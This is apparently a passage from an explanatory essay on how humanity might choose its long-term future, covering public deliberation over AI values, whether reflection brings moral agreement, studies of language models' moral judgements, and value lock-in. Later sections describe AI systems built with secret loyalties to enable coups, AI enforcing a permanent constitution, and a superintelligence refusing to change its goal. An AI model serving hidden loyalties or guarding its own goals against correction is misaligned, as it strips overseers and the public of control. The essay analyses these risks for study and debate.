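A more modest proposal would give guardians a veto over certain serious harms, such as creating minds that suffer, and leave other decisions to living voters. This avoids the problem of counting votes, but someone still has to judge which minds can suffer. Defenders of public procedures can reply that every way of choosing a future raises this question, and that an open procedure at least lets people challenge the answer.

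### Wants and judgements

A vote may be a fair way to combine people's tastes but a poor way to settle questions of fact, and a choice among futures involves both. Wanting to stay on Earth is partly a matter of taste, and each person is the authority on what they would enjoy, as when friends vote on where to eat. But everyone could be wrong about whether a digital mind can feel pain, just as a whole town could be wrong when it votes on whether a bridge is safe.

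The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet gave a reason to trust majorities. Suppose 1,001 people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 51 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 74 per cent of the time, or 98 per cent with 10,001 voters. But if each voter has only a 49 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 26 per cent of the time with 1,001 voters and 2 per cent with 10,001.

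Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that real voters influence one another, so their errors aren't independent. A panel of experts could also use the theorem to defend its own majority votes. And the theorem assumes there is a correct answer, which is awkward for people who favour democracy because they doubt anyone can identify moral truth.

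Few people have thought about population ethics or machine consciousness, which is a serious problem for a public procedure. Assemblies can teach their members about both subjects, but experts disagree about them, and the organisers choose which experts to invite. A natural compromise is to let specialists judge the facts and the public decide questions of value. Steingrüber and Baum also suggest combining expert judgement with public input, but they leave open how to divide the questions between experts and the public.

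Combining judgements can also produce contradictions. Suppose three members of an assembly agree to ban owning certain machines only if both the machines are conscious and consciousness gives a being the right not to be owned.

| Member | Are they conscious? | Does consciousness give that right? | Ban ownership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
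| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for a ban while a different majority rejects the ban itself. The machines are therefore freed if the organisers ask about the reasons and draw the conclusion themselves, but remain property if the organisers ask only about the ban. An assembly could agree in advance to vote on the reasons, which would at least make its decision easier to explain, but two of its three members would then oppose the result.

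### Who controls the procedure

AI mediators could gain the same kind of power as the person who orders the votes or words the question. Enríquez and colleagues report that language models tend to favour Western cultural values and to flatter their users, which can make extreme views more extreme. A mediator that writes the drafts also determines the options people can choose from, and a subtle bias might be hard to notice in text that everyone finds clear and fair. Organisers could publish all the contributions, as Huang and colleagues did, and have several independently built mediators work on the same question. People could also insist on adding their own drafts.

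However, nobody can rely on openness if those who run the AI can ignore the result. In OpenAI's study, the company's internal reviewers made the final decision. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) review an earlier OpenAI programme that paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take part, and suggest that better forms of participation may come from outside the technology industry. An assembly would need some power over developers and governments, so a fair procedure depends on preventing a few people or organisations from gaining too much power.

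The rules of the procedure need a justification too. Steingrüber and Baum observe that any democratic method assumes some values, such as an equal vote for everyone, which some of the people it governs may reject. If the organisers include only principles that everybody accepts, those principles may be too thin to guide an AI. If they add more, they again impose values on people who disagree.

Steingrüber and Baum offer a partial solution for today's products. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce its user if the user can easily switch to another assistant. This solution doesn't work for a single decision about all the reachable galaxies, because people couldn't switch to an alternative. Defenders of a public procedure can answer that people don't need a perfect justification before they start. They could adopt a provisional procedure and use it to improve its own rules,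 much as Yudkowsky hoped people would replace the first version of his process. The losers would still have a complaint, but probably a weaker one than if a company or an army had decided for them.

That process could take a long time. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys after patients and others complained that the old ones were unfair. Public consultation led to a ten-factor formula that doctors and patient groups widely praised, but it took 20 years. The Habermas Machine can draft a statement in seconds, yet Enríquez and colleagues argue that people can't be hurried into understanding one another and changing their minds. A decision about distant galaxies could wait 20 years with very little loss, but the first laws on digital minds may be needed much sooner.

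## Whether reflection would bring people to agree

Bargains and fair votes are ways of coping with disagreement. If careful thought would eventually end the disagreement, people would need them only temporarily, and it would make sense to wait for the answer or let an AI find it. If people would still disagree as much after careful thought, sharing out the future is the better plan.

According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, reaching a mostly-great future without bargaining would require most people with power to come to the same correct conclusion and act on it. Forethought calls this *widespread, accurate and motivational convergence*.

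People who begin with different causes will end up working for the same future only if enough of them want to do good *de dicto*, meaning whatever the good turns out to be. This motivation is unusual. Suppose Alice gives money to fight poverty because she thinks this does the most good. If she would switch to another cause on learning that it did more, she wants to do good *de dicto*. If she would carry on regardless, she cares about the poor but not about the good in this sense.

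With this kind of convergence, it would hardly matter who was in charge. Even a dictator would work out what was best, come to want it and mostly bring it about. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such convergence is unlikely, even if nothing goes badly wrong before people have had time to reflect. They say a surprising number of their essay's early readers believed it would happen.

### The case for expecting agreement

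Many moral disputes are partly disputes about facts. Two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia may both want to protect vulnerable patients and disagree only about how legalisation would affect those patients. Other disputes come from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit if somebody pointed them out.

Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, calls a moral disagreement *fundamental* if it would persist among people who were rational, willing to change their minds given new evidence, and fully informed about the non-moral facts. Because nobody has met such people, optimists can say that the disagreements we see may not be fundamental.

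People who expect reflection to bring agreement can also point out that, over the past two centuries, opinion in much of the world has moved the same way on slavery, democracy and the position of women. Most dictatorships now falsely claim to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of three rival moral theories support the same principles, and he compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different sides.

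Superintelligent advisers might speed up progress in ethics. Bostrom has compared our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do it. If he is right, ethics may have progressed slowly more because of the limits of human brains than because of the subject itself. Forethought expects that each person could one day run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years, and compare the results.

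Some values could also spread without persuading anyone. People who care about the distant future have more reason to save. If one group's wealth grows by 3 per cent a year and another's by 1 per cent, the first group's wealth relative to the second's will be about 18,000 times greater after 500 years. But people can be just as patient because they hold a false creed or want to live for ever as because they are altruistic. This process also won't have time to work if people make the main decisions soon.

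### Why present agreement may not last

People with rival views of what is good agree about medicine and money today, but they may stop agreeing once they can design new minds. Forethought compares two such views to two lists of improvements. Both lists might begin with curing easily treatable diseases and ending extreme poverty, but further down they could diverge, with the best future on one view ruling out the best future on the other.

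Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy for decades while the US government tried to suppress it. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Such pressure changes what people believe as well as what they say, but the resulting agreement doesn't show that they would agree if the pressure were removed.

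So far, no one has done much moral reflection. Forethought models moral views as points on a plane, where everyone starts at the same point and reflection moves each person in small random steps. Because the steps partly cancel out, a person's typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection takes them only ten times as far. Two people are typically √2 times as far from each other as from the start, because both have moved.

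Suppose a year of reflection typically moves a person 10 metres. The last column below adds a pull towards one particular view, which removes 2 per cent of the remaining distance to that view each year. Forethought's model does not include this pull.

| Years of reflection | Distance from the start | Distance between two people | Distance between two people, with a pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | 14 m | 14 m |
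| 100 | 100 m | 141 m | 70 m |
| 10,000 | 1,000 m | 1,414 m | 71 m |

In a purely random walk, nothing moves people's views in a particular direction, so they drift apart forever, though more and more slowly. Optimists believe that better arguments do move people in a particular direction. Because the model rules this out by assumption, it shows what divergence would look like but is no evidence that it will happen.

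Even a weak pull stops the drift, but it doesn't bring everyone to the same place. With these numbers, people end up about 50 metres from the view that attracts them, and at any given time only about 1 per cent are within 5 metres of it. For someone with a fussy moral view, that may be too few. For everyone to get there, the random steps would also have to shrink, as they might if reflection steadily removed people's mistakes.

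Forethought also has several doubts about the argument from history. We got our values from the same process that we are now judging, so it is no surprise that history seems to lead towards them. The essay illustrates this with a passage from Douglas Hofstadter, in which he and his friends watch the sun set over the sea from different points along a beach, and the line of light on the water seems to point straight at each of them.

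The shift towards liberal values may also have causes that won't last. It could be an accident of which countries industrialised first and won the major wars, or it could reflect what works in an economy that needs educated workers. If AI does nearly all the work, that need will disappear. Much past progress also came from oppressed people protesting, but engineers could design digital minds that never complain, and people who might never exist can't complain either.

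Not everyone would agree that the record shows progress. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people. A total utilitarian could see the fall in family size as an enormous loss.

### What surveys show

The World Values Survey has asked people around the world about their values since 1981. As countries industrialise and then move towards knowledge-based work, their people tend to become less traditional and care more about self-expression. This fits the optimists' account, but countries can all move in the same direction and still grow further apart.

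In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested whether countries' values had moved closer together or further apart. They used about 406,000 people's answers to 40 questions, from 76 countries surveyed at least twice by 2022. For each question, they measured how widely the countries' average answers were spread. The spread had grown on 27 of the 40 questions, most of all on those about tolerance and obedience. It more than doubled on whether homosexuality can be justified. Over the same period, geographic proximity became a better predictor of whether two countries had similar values. Forethought mentions the study in a footnote but says it hasn't vetted it.

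Some of this divergence may come from countries moving along the same path at different speeds. Between about 2000 and 2020, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap widened by half, but Hong Kong had almost reached Canada's earlier level.

The share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia but rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan. So greater wealth and contact between countries don't reliably bring agreement. But most of the people surveyed had probably never studied these questions at length, so the results are weak evidence of where long reflection would lead.

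Professional philosophers have at least spent years thinking about such questions. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of 1,785 philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards *moral realism*, the view that there are objective moral facts, and 26 per cent favoured antirealism. Support for the main theories of right action was split almost evenly, with 37 per cent for virtue ethics, 32 per cent for deontology and 31 per cent for consequentialism.

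Philosophers agreed more about some particular cases than about theories. About 77 per cent would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a lifetime of pleasant illusions, and only 13 per cent would accept. Neither result is a very good guide to the long run, because philosophers build careers by disagreeing, and a few decades of work is very little compared with the reflection that superintelligence might allow. Still, the even split over theories is a reason to doubt that more intelligence and effort would be enough to bring people to agree.

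### If there are moral facts

MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, because the facts could lead people with very different starting points to the same beliefs. But they think people would be less willing to act on those beliefs. A moral truth that doesn't depend on what anyone wants could be very far from what people want, and might strike most of them as alien.

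Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs necessarily motivate people. *Internalists* think that believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, people who suspect that morality demands great sacrifices have a reason not to find out whether it does. *Externalists* think that a person can accept a moral claim and feel no motive to act on it. If they are right, a whole society could learn the moral truth and ignore it.

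People can also limit what their advisers look into. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry out their plans rather than whether the plans are mistaken. Most people would buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after ages of reflection, they would no longer think their partner deserved special treatment. Explaining the conclusions of such reflection might not help much either. Forethought imagines trying to convince a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy matters.

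A machine might ignore moral truth too. The philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that a superintelligence told to make paperclips could reason about ethics, so it would realise that killing everyone for paperclips was wrong and change its goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine would judge any new goal by its present one. Switching to protecting ecosystems, for example, would usually mean fewer paperclips, so the machine would refuse. Häggström leaves open whether moral realism would change this. Humans are less sure what they ultimately want, so good arguments and bad influences can both change them more easily.

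The motive might not need to be strong if great wealth leaves people with few selfish things to buy. The evidence so far is discouraging but not decisive. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would produce $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and Forethought estimates that they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. However, they reinvest most of their income, and their giving may be between 20 and 50 per cent of what they spend.

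Selfishness would do little harm if one kind of moral realism were true, in which goodness is a quality of experience that we notice directly, as we notice that pain is bad. People looking for the best experiences for themselves would then discover what is good and fill the world with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in this idea but don't think anyone should be confident of it. The best experiences might also be ones that no human could have while remaining human, in which case selfish people would have no reason to create them.

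The argument that people would ignore the truth is plausible for people as they are now. It is less convincing over very long periods, because people could raise their children differently or alter their own motives. But they would have to want these changes, and the people least interested in morality would be the least likely to make them.

### If there are none

If there are no objective moral facts, what is good might depend on what each person would want after reflection. People would then have less trouble acting on their conclusions, since these would come from their own desires. But Forethought sees little reason for different people to reach the same conclusions.

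Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which of a vast range of possible experiences is best, and what size and type of mind produces it most efficiently. People who also value knowledge or beauty would have to decide how to weigh these against pleasure, and whether the value of each good levels off as its amount increases. People might even disagree about how to reflect, for example about how far to trust an intuition that conflicts with a simple theory.

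People can share most of their values and still want very different futures, because small differences add up. If two people have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each question, independently of the others, their chance of agreeing on all ten of ten questions is about 35 per cent, and on all thirty of thirty it is about 4 per cent. These figures are too low, because real answers aren't independent and someone's view on one question often settles several others.

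Some readers told Forethought that, after reflection, they would expect to want other people to get what those people want. That would make agreement easier. Forethought replies that both the readers and the other people may change beyond recognition, and compares the readers to a six-year-old who is sure a classmate will be their best friend forever.

This part of the argument also depends on how much people lose when others disagree with them. Someone with an easygoing view, who cares mainly that their family and friends live well and that nothing horrible happens elsewhere, doesn't need the rest of the universe to share their ideals. Forethought doubts that many readers of its essay have such preferences. They may be common among the general public, and antirealism gives no reason to think those people are mistaken. So if antirealism is true, complete agreement is unlikely, but fewer people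 may need it.

According to Hassan, many philosophers have argued that if fundamental moral disagreements exist, moral realism is false. If they are right, watching well-informed people reflect would teach us about morality as well as about people. Any agreement would need careful interpretation, since people might agree only because they share an evolutionary history or have listened to the same persuasive AI.

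### Whether AI systems agree

Language models already give many moral judgements. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that the preferences of different models become much more strongly correlated as the models grow. It suggests that this happens because developers train them on much the same text. If so, the models did not reach their agreement independently.

It is less clear whether better models also agree more with people. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models come closer to human preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that more capable models move further from a human baseline, although it used a small sample of questions and answers.

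Models and people may give different reasons for the same verdict. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short moral problems to human annotators and several models. Three leading models agreed with one another on 91 per cent of verdicts, compared with 88 per cent for the humans. The researchers also asked which principles made an action wrong. Of the principles chosen by at least one judge in a pair, both judges chose an average of 69 per cent when they were two leading models, 42 per cent when they were two humans, and 35 per cent when they were a human and a model. Judges who agree about today's cases for different reasons may disagree about new ones.

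The effect of extra reasoning bears more directly on whether reflection helps. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 scenarios, with reasoning turned on and off. With reasoning off, the models disagreed about 21 scenarios. On those 21, turning reasoning on raised the average number of model pairs that agreed from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10.

That looks like convergence, but Madur picked those scenarios because the models had disagreed on them, so agreement could be expected to rise somewhat by chance. Agreement across all 100 scenarios barely changed, so the models must have begun to disagree about some of the others. The result also fails a stricter statistical test that accounts for the number of comparisons.

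Reasoning can also make a model easier to mislead. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), models followed hints about facts more readily when the hints were correct, but followed moral hints about equally often whether they were good or bad. When bad moral hints appealed to authority, GPT-4o, an older model, followed them about 10 per cent of the time at baseline and 56 per cent when it could reason at length.

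Models also change their answers after discussion with each other, though not always because they have learned something. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that copies of a single model shift towards utilitarian judgements when they deliberate in groups. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that models moved towards consensus while losing up to 72 per cent of the facts relevant to the issue.

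In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), models representing different stakeholders reached full consensus in 6 per cent of debates when they could only argue. The figure rose to about 95 per cent once they could vote on a compromise that incorporated their objections. This is better evidence that the models can bargain than that their views converge, because a party can vote for a compromise without changing its view of what would be best.

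### The argument against seeking power

Forethought rejects the conclusion that you should get as much power as you can if a mostly-great future is a narrow target and nobody else will come to share your values. It considers a world where almost no one converges even in good conditions, a world where humans converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs, and a world where a fairly large share of humans, aliens and AIs converge.

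Many people believe that reflection would lead humans to agree with each other, but not with other intelligent beings. Forethought thinks this is less likely than the alternatives, because shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to a narrow target. Something else would have to lead people there, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, and this would probably lead other intelligent beings there too.

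That leaves almost no convergence or broad convergence. Suppose there is almost none, and you have a billionth of the world's power. The future is then on track to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be if you had all the power, because you might influence some important decisions and make some good trades. If you spend your life seeking power and multiply your share by a hundred, that fraction rises to about a millionth.

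Suppose there is broad convergence, the chance of survival is 80 per cent, and futures in which humanity survives are worth 10 per cent as much as the best feasible one. Raising the chance of survival by 1 in 100,000 then adds 0.00001 × 0.1, which is also a millionth of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a person who devotes their life to the problem can do better than that. They conclude that people should act mainly as if broad convergence is possible, even though they don't expect everyone to converge.

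The comparison is sensitive to how likely broad convergence is. Someone who thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance of broad convergence and a 90 per cent chance of none would have to raise the chance of survival by 9 in 100,000 for the two strategies to be equally good. If 10,000 people could together raise the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, each would contribute 1 in 100,000, which is far too little. If 1,000 people could do it, each would contribute 10 in 100,000, which is just enough. So the argument works best when few people are working on the problem and each can make a large difference.

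MacAskill has another reason for focusing on broad convergence, though the essay calls it much more debatable. He expects he would care more about what happens to distant galaxies if people converge than if they don't. Without convergence, his considered values would probably be closer to ordinary ones, and less would be at stake. This reason doesn't apply to readers whose values wouldn't change in this way.

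According to a footnote, the argument fails for people who are already extremely powerful. Someone with a thousandth of the world's power who multiplied it by a hundred would have a tenth of it. In a world without convergence, that could be worth about a tenth of everything they wanted, while making survival certain in a world with convergence would add only 2 per cent of the best feasible value. The argument therefore gives the least reason for restraint to heads of government and leaders of AI companies, who are most able to take control. They would need a different reason to hold back, such as the view that nobody may impose a future on everyone else.

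### Evidence that would change the assessment

People from very different moral traditions could reflect separately, with AI advisers trained on different material. If they reached the same unexpected answer to a question in population ethics, for example, that would be strong evidence of convergence. A familiar answer would be weaker evidence, because the participants' earlier opinions could more easily explain it. Developers could run a similar test by training models on separate collections of text and checking whether the models' values still grew more alike as the models became more capable.

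Researchers would also have to check whether people acted on their conclusions. They could follow participants for several years to see whether those who changed their minds also changed how they voted or what they donated. The World Values Survey's eighth wave, planned for 2024 to 2026, should show whether countries' values are still diverging, but not what people would think after long reflection.

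If advanced AI could simulate the same person reflecting many times, with the arguments in a different order each time, researchers could test this more directly by comparing the values each simulation reached. If those values differed widely, there would be little reason to expect eight billion people to agree after reflection.

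## Whether a choice made now would last

A decision about the long-run future, even a unanimous one, affects that future only if it lasts. Rulers have often tried to fix what later generations would believe, and many failed. Mary I of England burned Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and punished people who stayed away from Anglican services. The Khmer Rouge abolished religion in Cambodia in the 1970s, yet most Cambodians today are Buddhists.

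Sceptics conclude that the effects of our actions will *wash out*, fading until the distant future is much as it would have been anyway. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, argues against them, partly on the grounds that some purges worked. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But preserving a belief is harder than wiping one out, because every new generation has to accept it, while a belief with no followers usually stays lost.

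Sceptics usually make an exception for extinction, which they accept would be permanent. Forethought thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would probably build a civilisation eventually. If none did, there is about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances are a half, human extinction leaves the region empty only a quarter of the time. Someone who expects the replacements to be as good as us should then value preventing extinction about 75 per cent less than before. Someone who expects them to be worse is predicting how a civilisation's origins will affect it in the very distant future, and so needs a reason to think nobody can make a similar prediction about a world led by the United States rather than China. Two human societies may be far more alike than humans and aliens are, but even a small difference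 between them can matter if it lasts.

### Futures that nobody chooses

Competition might determine the future before anyone gets to choose it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The main example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so their numbers grew. When the two groups fought over land, the farmers tended to win, and the hunter-gatherers moved, died or took up farming. After thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer, though nobody had planned it.

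Competitive pressure is easy to forget today because economies have grown faster than populations, so countries can restrict nuclear power or ban genetic engineering and still prosper. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi explains why this period, which Hanson calls the "dreamtime", may end. The laws of nature probably set a best way of doing each task, so growth from better technology must eventually slow down. But digital minds are easy to copy, and their numbers could catch up with the available wealth. Minds that spent resources on anything except working and multiplying would then lose out to minds that didn't. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds might stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete.

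Assadi sees three possible protections. A world government could forbid practices that give an advantage but lead somewhere nobody wants. Rival powers could agree to hold back, as countries did with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its rivals, as hunter-gatherers on remote islands could before farmers had ships to reach them. If all three are necessary conditions for avoiding an evolutionary future in the sense that at least one must hold, then

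P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

where each probability assumes that the earlier protections are missing. Someone who gives each protection an even chance must accept a probability of at least 12.5 per cent. Assadi argues that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence, but being 80 per cent sure of each protection is enough to bring the minimum below 1 per cent. That is less reassuring than it looks. A world that had failed to form a government might also be bad at making agreements, and a world government could collapse after a million years with most of the future still to come.

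Joe Carlsmith separates two ways in which competition could ruin the future. In the first, an arms race, both sides would rather spend less, so both gain from an agreement. In the second, harder case, good values are themselves a handicap. Optimists hope that they aren't, because people with good values can copy any strategy that works. For example, a utilitarian competing with a machine that wants paperclips can gather resources just as the machine does and only use them differently. But Carlsmith also imagines locust-like agents that want only to spread and consume. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, which nobody with another use for the galaxy would do. Because they want to burn galaxies, they also have no reason to make a deal to limit it.

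A locust world might have some value, since its inhabitants would probably have to be clever enough to build spaceships, and any mind that clever may be conscious. Locusts also might not get far if star systems are easy to defend. One of Carlsmith's readers puts the chance of that at about 80 per cent, and so expects unrestrained locusts to reduce the future's value by about a fifth. Avoiding that loss could mean stopping anyone, anywhere, from creating such agents. Carlsmith finds this degree of control frightening, but thinks the best futures would need a good deal of it.

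### How AI could make a choice last

Past upheaval doesn't show that upheaval will continue forever. As Forethought points out, a roulette ball moves unpredictably but always ends up in one slot. People have had little control over the distant future because they die, can't determine their successors' values and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. Advanced AI might remove all three limits.

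Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make this argument at length in *AGI and Lock-in*. They define a feature of society as becoming locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less so afterwards. A society can therefore be locked in even if it keeps changing, or if its rulers could change course but never will.

Suppose that one dominant power wants to preserve a constitution. According to Forethought's summary of the argument, it could take four steps:

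1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives the AI the means to enforce it, for example by building military and police robots that obey the constitution and stop anyone from making robots that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AI in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original AI from time to time, to check that the working versions still have the same goals after years of learning.

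The fourth step would be like asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means. But even a perfectly preserved original will face questions its makers never considered. Madison had no view on whether each copy of a digital mind should get a vote, so his ghost's answer would be a new decision. The procedure also assumes that engineers have learned how to steer the AI, since otherwise it would preserve a mistake.

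Two rival powers could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way if each could check that the other's machines were loyal to the treaty. Assadi casts doubt on such checks by citing a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote software for verifying nuclear disarmament that looked legitimate to expert reviewers but contained a hidden trick. The winning program could identify an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could have got credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Better tools for reading an AI's inner workings might make such cheating harder.

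Rulers could last as long as the rules they make. Forethought suggests that if Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime could also design its subjects, most of whom would probably be digital. If it knew they would never rebel, it would not need to spy on them. Free societies could also stop making moral progress. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works similarly, parents who designed their children to share their principles would end it. People might also edit their own minds. Someone who chose to obey a religious teacher, and to keep wanting to obey, would probably never undo the change.

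Fewer outside shocks would threaten these arrangements. Once people had invented everything they could, no new technology would upset the balance of power, and better forecasting would help rulers prepare for floods and epidemics. Foreign rivals would no longer be a danger if one power dominated the world, or if no power could conquer another.

If star systems are easy to defend, their first owners can keep them indefinitely. Even if governments auctioned the systems to avoid a scramble, whoever was richest at the time could make that advantage permanent. Forethought estimates that sending small, very fast probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so an hour of its output equals more than 100,000 years of all the sunlight that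 falls here. Launching all those probes would therefore first require an enormous industry in space, although a few early probes would need far less.

The protections against competition that Assadi lists would also help a choice last. Competition may decide the future if none of them appears, but if one does, whoever is in power at the time may decide it.

MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through changes other than extinction or AI takeover. It is as if three equally important coin tosses determined how good the future will be, and one of them happened this century. The figure is a personal judgement, and the argument behind it is still at an early stage. A post on the blog Cold Takes discusses lock-in as a weak point in its writer's case that this may be the most important century, and calls the writer's earlier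 treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

### Lock-in escape velocity

A group could gain permanent control without having the means to rule forever at the start. Suppose the leaders of a new world government can be fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure 40, and so on. Forethought calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. The point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

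Whether this works depends on how the risk changes from one stage to the next. If the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every stage, they have about a 35 per cent chance of keeping it through ten stages, which add up to 10,230 years, and about a 4 per cent chance of keeping it through thirty, which add up to nearly 11 billion. But if the risk halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. Rulers in the past faced growing risks as they aged and their allies began to look for a successor. A sceptic has to argue that something would keep the risk from falling even for rulers who don't age.

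Even well-meaning leaders might feel obliged to keep power, because giving it up would risk a later takeover by people they consider fascists. The process could also preserve something good. John Adams, quoted by Assadi, wrote in 1787 that America's new institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years". If the United States built superintelligence first and wrote its liberal ideals into institutions that AI enforced, Adams could turn out to be right. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* applies the same idea to reflection. A society that secured a short period for careful thought could use it to arrange a longer one.

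### When a few people choose for everyone

Whoever builds the first superintelligence has to decide whom it obeys. Forethought thinks the most obvious answer would be the project's governing board. If AI soon did more than 99 per cent of the world's work, the board of a company or a government programme could, without anyone having planned a coup, end up deciding what happened to everyone, including whether to give any power back.

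Somebody might plan a coup, and Forethought describes three ways AI could help. Leaders could build systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to an institution. They could build secret loyalties into systems that seem neutral. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that excels at strategy, cyberwarfare or designing weapons. Coups have usually depended on soldiers who were willing to follow orders, but a leader with an army of machines would not have to persuade soldiers.

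A dictator could still choose to reflect carefully or to hand power back. Forethought thinks careful reflection would become less likely, because a dictator would not have to justify their moral views or listen to opposing arguments. It also thinks extremely bad outcomes, such as a ruler torturing enemies for entertainment, are more likely than if an average person became dictator, because those who seize power are more likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. There would also be nobody to trade with, because decisions would reflect only one person's values.

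People could also lose their influence without any ruler gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument by Kulveit and others that the economy, culture and governments could each drift away from what people want as AI changes the incentives that drive them. Measures against coups would do little to stop this, because nobody would be plotting to seize power.

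### Safeguards that would themselves have to last

Forethought's barriers to autocracy include requiring AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and limiting what even senior executives can do with the most powerful systems. Armed forces could buy their AI from several companies, and more than one branch of government could oversee it. These measures can conflict with Forethought's aim of slowing an intelligence explosion. A country with a large lead could pause and still stay ahead, but that lead would also let it dominate the world. Forethought therefore prefers plans that spread power within the leading country or among several democracies. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have some bargaining power because the most advanced chips depend on their factories and equipment.

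Rules on space would also protect people on Earth. A country that captured a large part of the Sun's energy could outgrow every other country without going to war. One proposed limit would take effect only once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. That could be too late. If the space economy doubled every six months while the Earth's stood still, it would grow from 1 per cent to equal size in a little over three years. By then, the country or company the rule was meant to restrain might be strong enough to ignore it.

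Expiry dates have a similar weakness. A law that lapses after 20 years can change the electorate that votes on renewing it. Suppose a law lets companies own digital minds, and the companies create billions of minds that enjoy being owned before it lapses. If the minds can vote, they will renew the law, and if they can't, their owners may have become rich enough to get it renewed anyway. An expiry date works only if another rule stops the law from changing who votes on its renewal.

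That other rule would have to outlast the laws it governs, and so would a general rule that all laws expire, since otherwise a legislature could repeal it. The most secure way to protect such a rule might be to have AI enforce it, through the same four steps that could preserve any other constitution, but then the rule itself would be locked in.

Defenders can reply that fixing a procedure is different from fixing a goal. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, and they include the ability to change those goals later. On this definition, a society that could not change its goals would have lost some control even if it achieved all of them. A permanent rule that protects the ability to change course could therefore give people more control, much as a permanent ban on selling oneself into slavery protects a person's freedom.

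But a procedure still has to specify who can vote and who interprets the rules, and those choices favour some futures over others. Forethought also warns that a world that at first committed only to a few minimal moral norms might end up with much more extensive lock-in. A less drastic safeguard would allow repeal but make it slow, for example by requiring two votes held ten years apart. That would obstruct a sudden seizure of power and still let later generations correct a mistake. It would not stop a group that could stay in power for all ten years, and the delay would also protect a badly designed safeguard.

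### How soon the choice might come

When Forethought published its essay in August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI, on one definition, a 77 per cent chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90 per cent chance by 2100. A summary of the essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at more than one in three. After such an explosion, many of the technologies that could make a choice last would arrive in quick succession.

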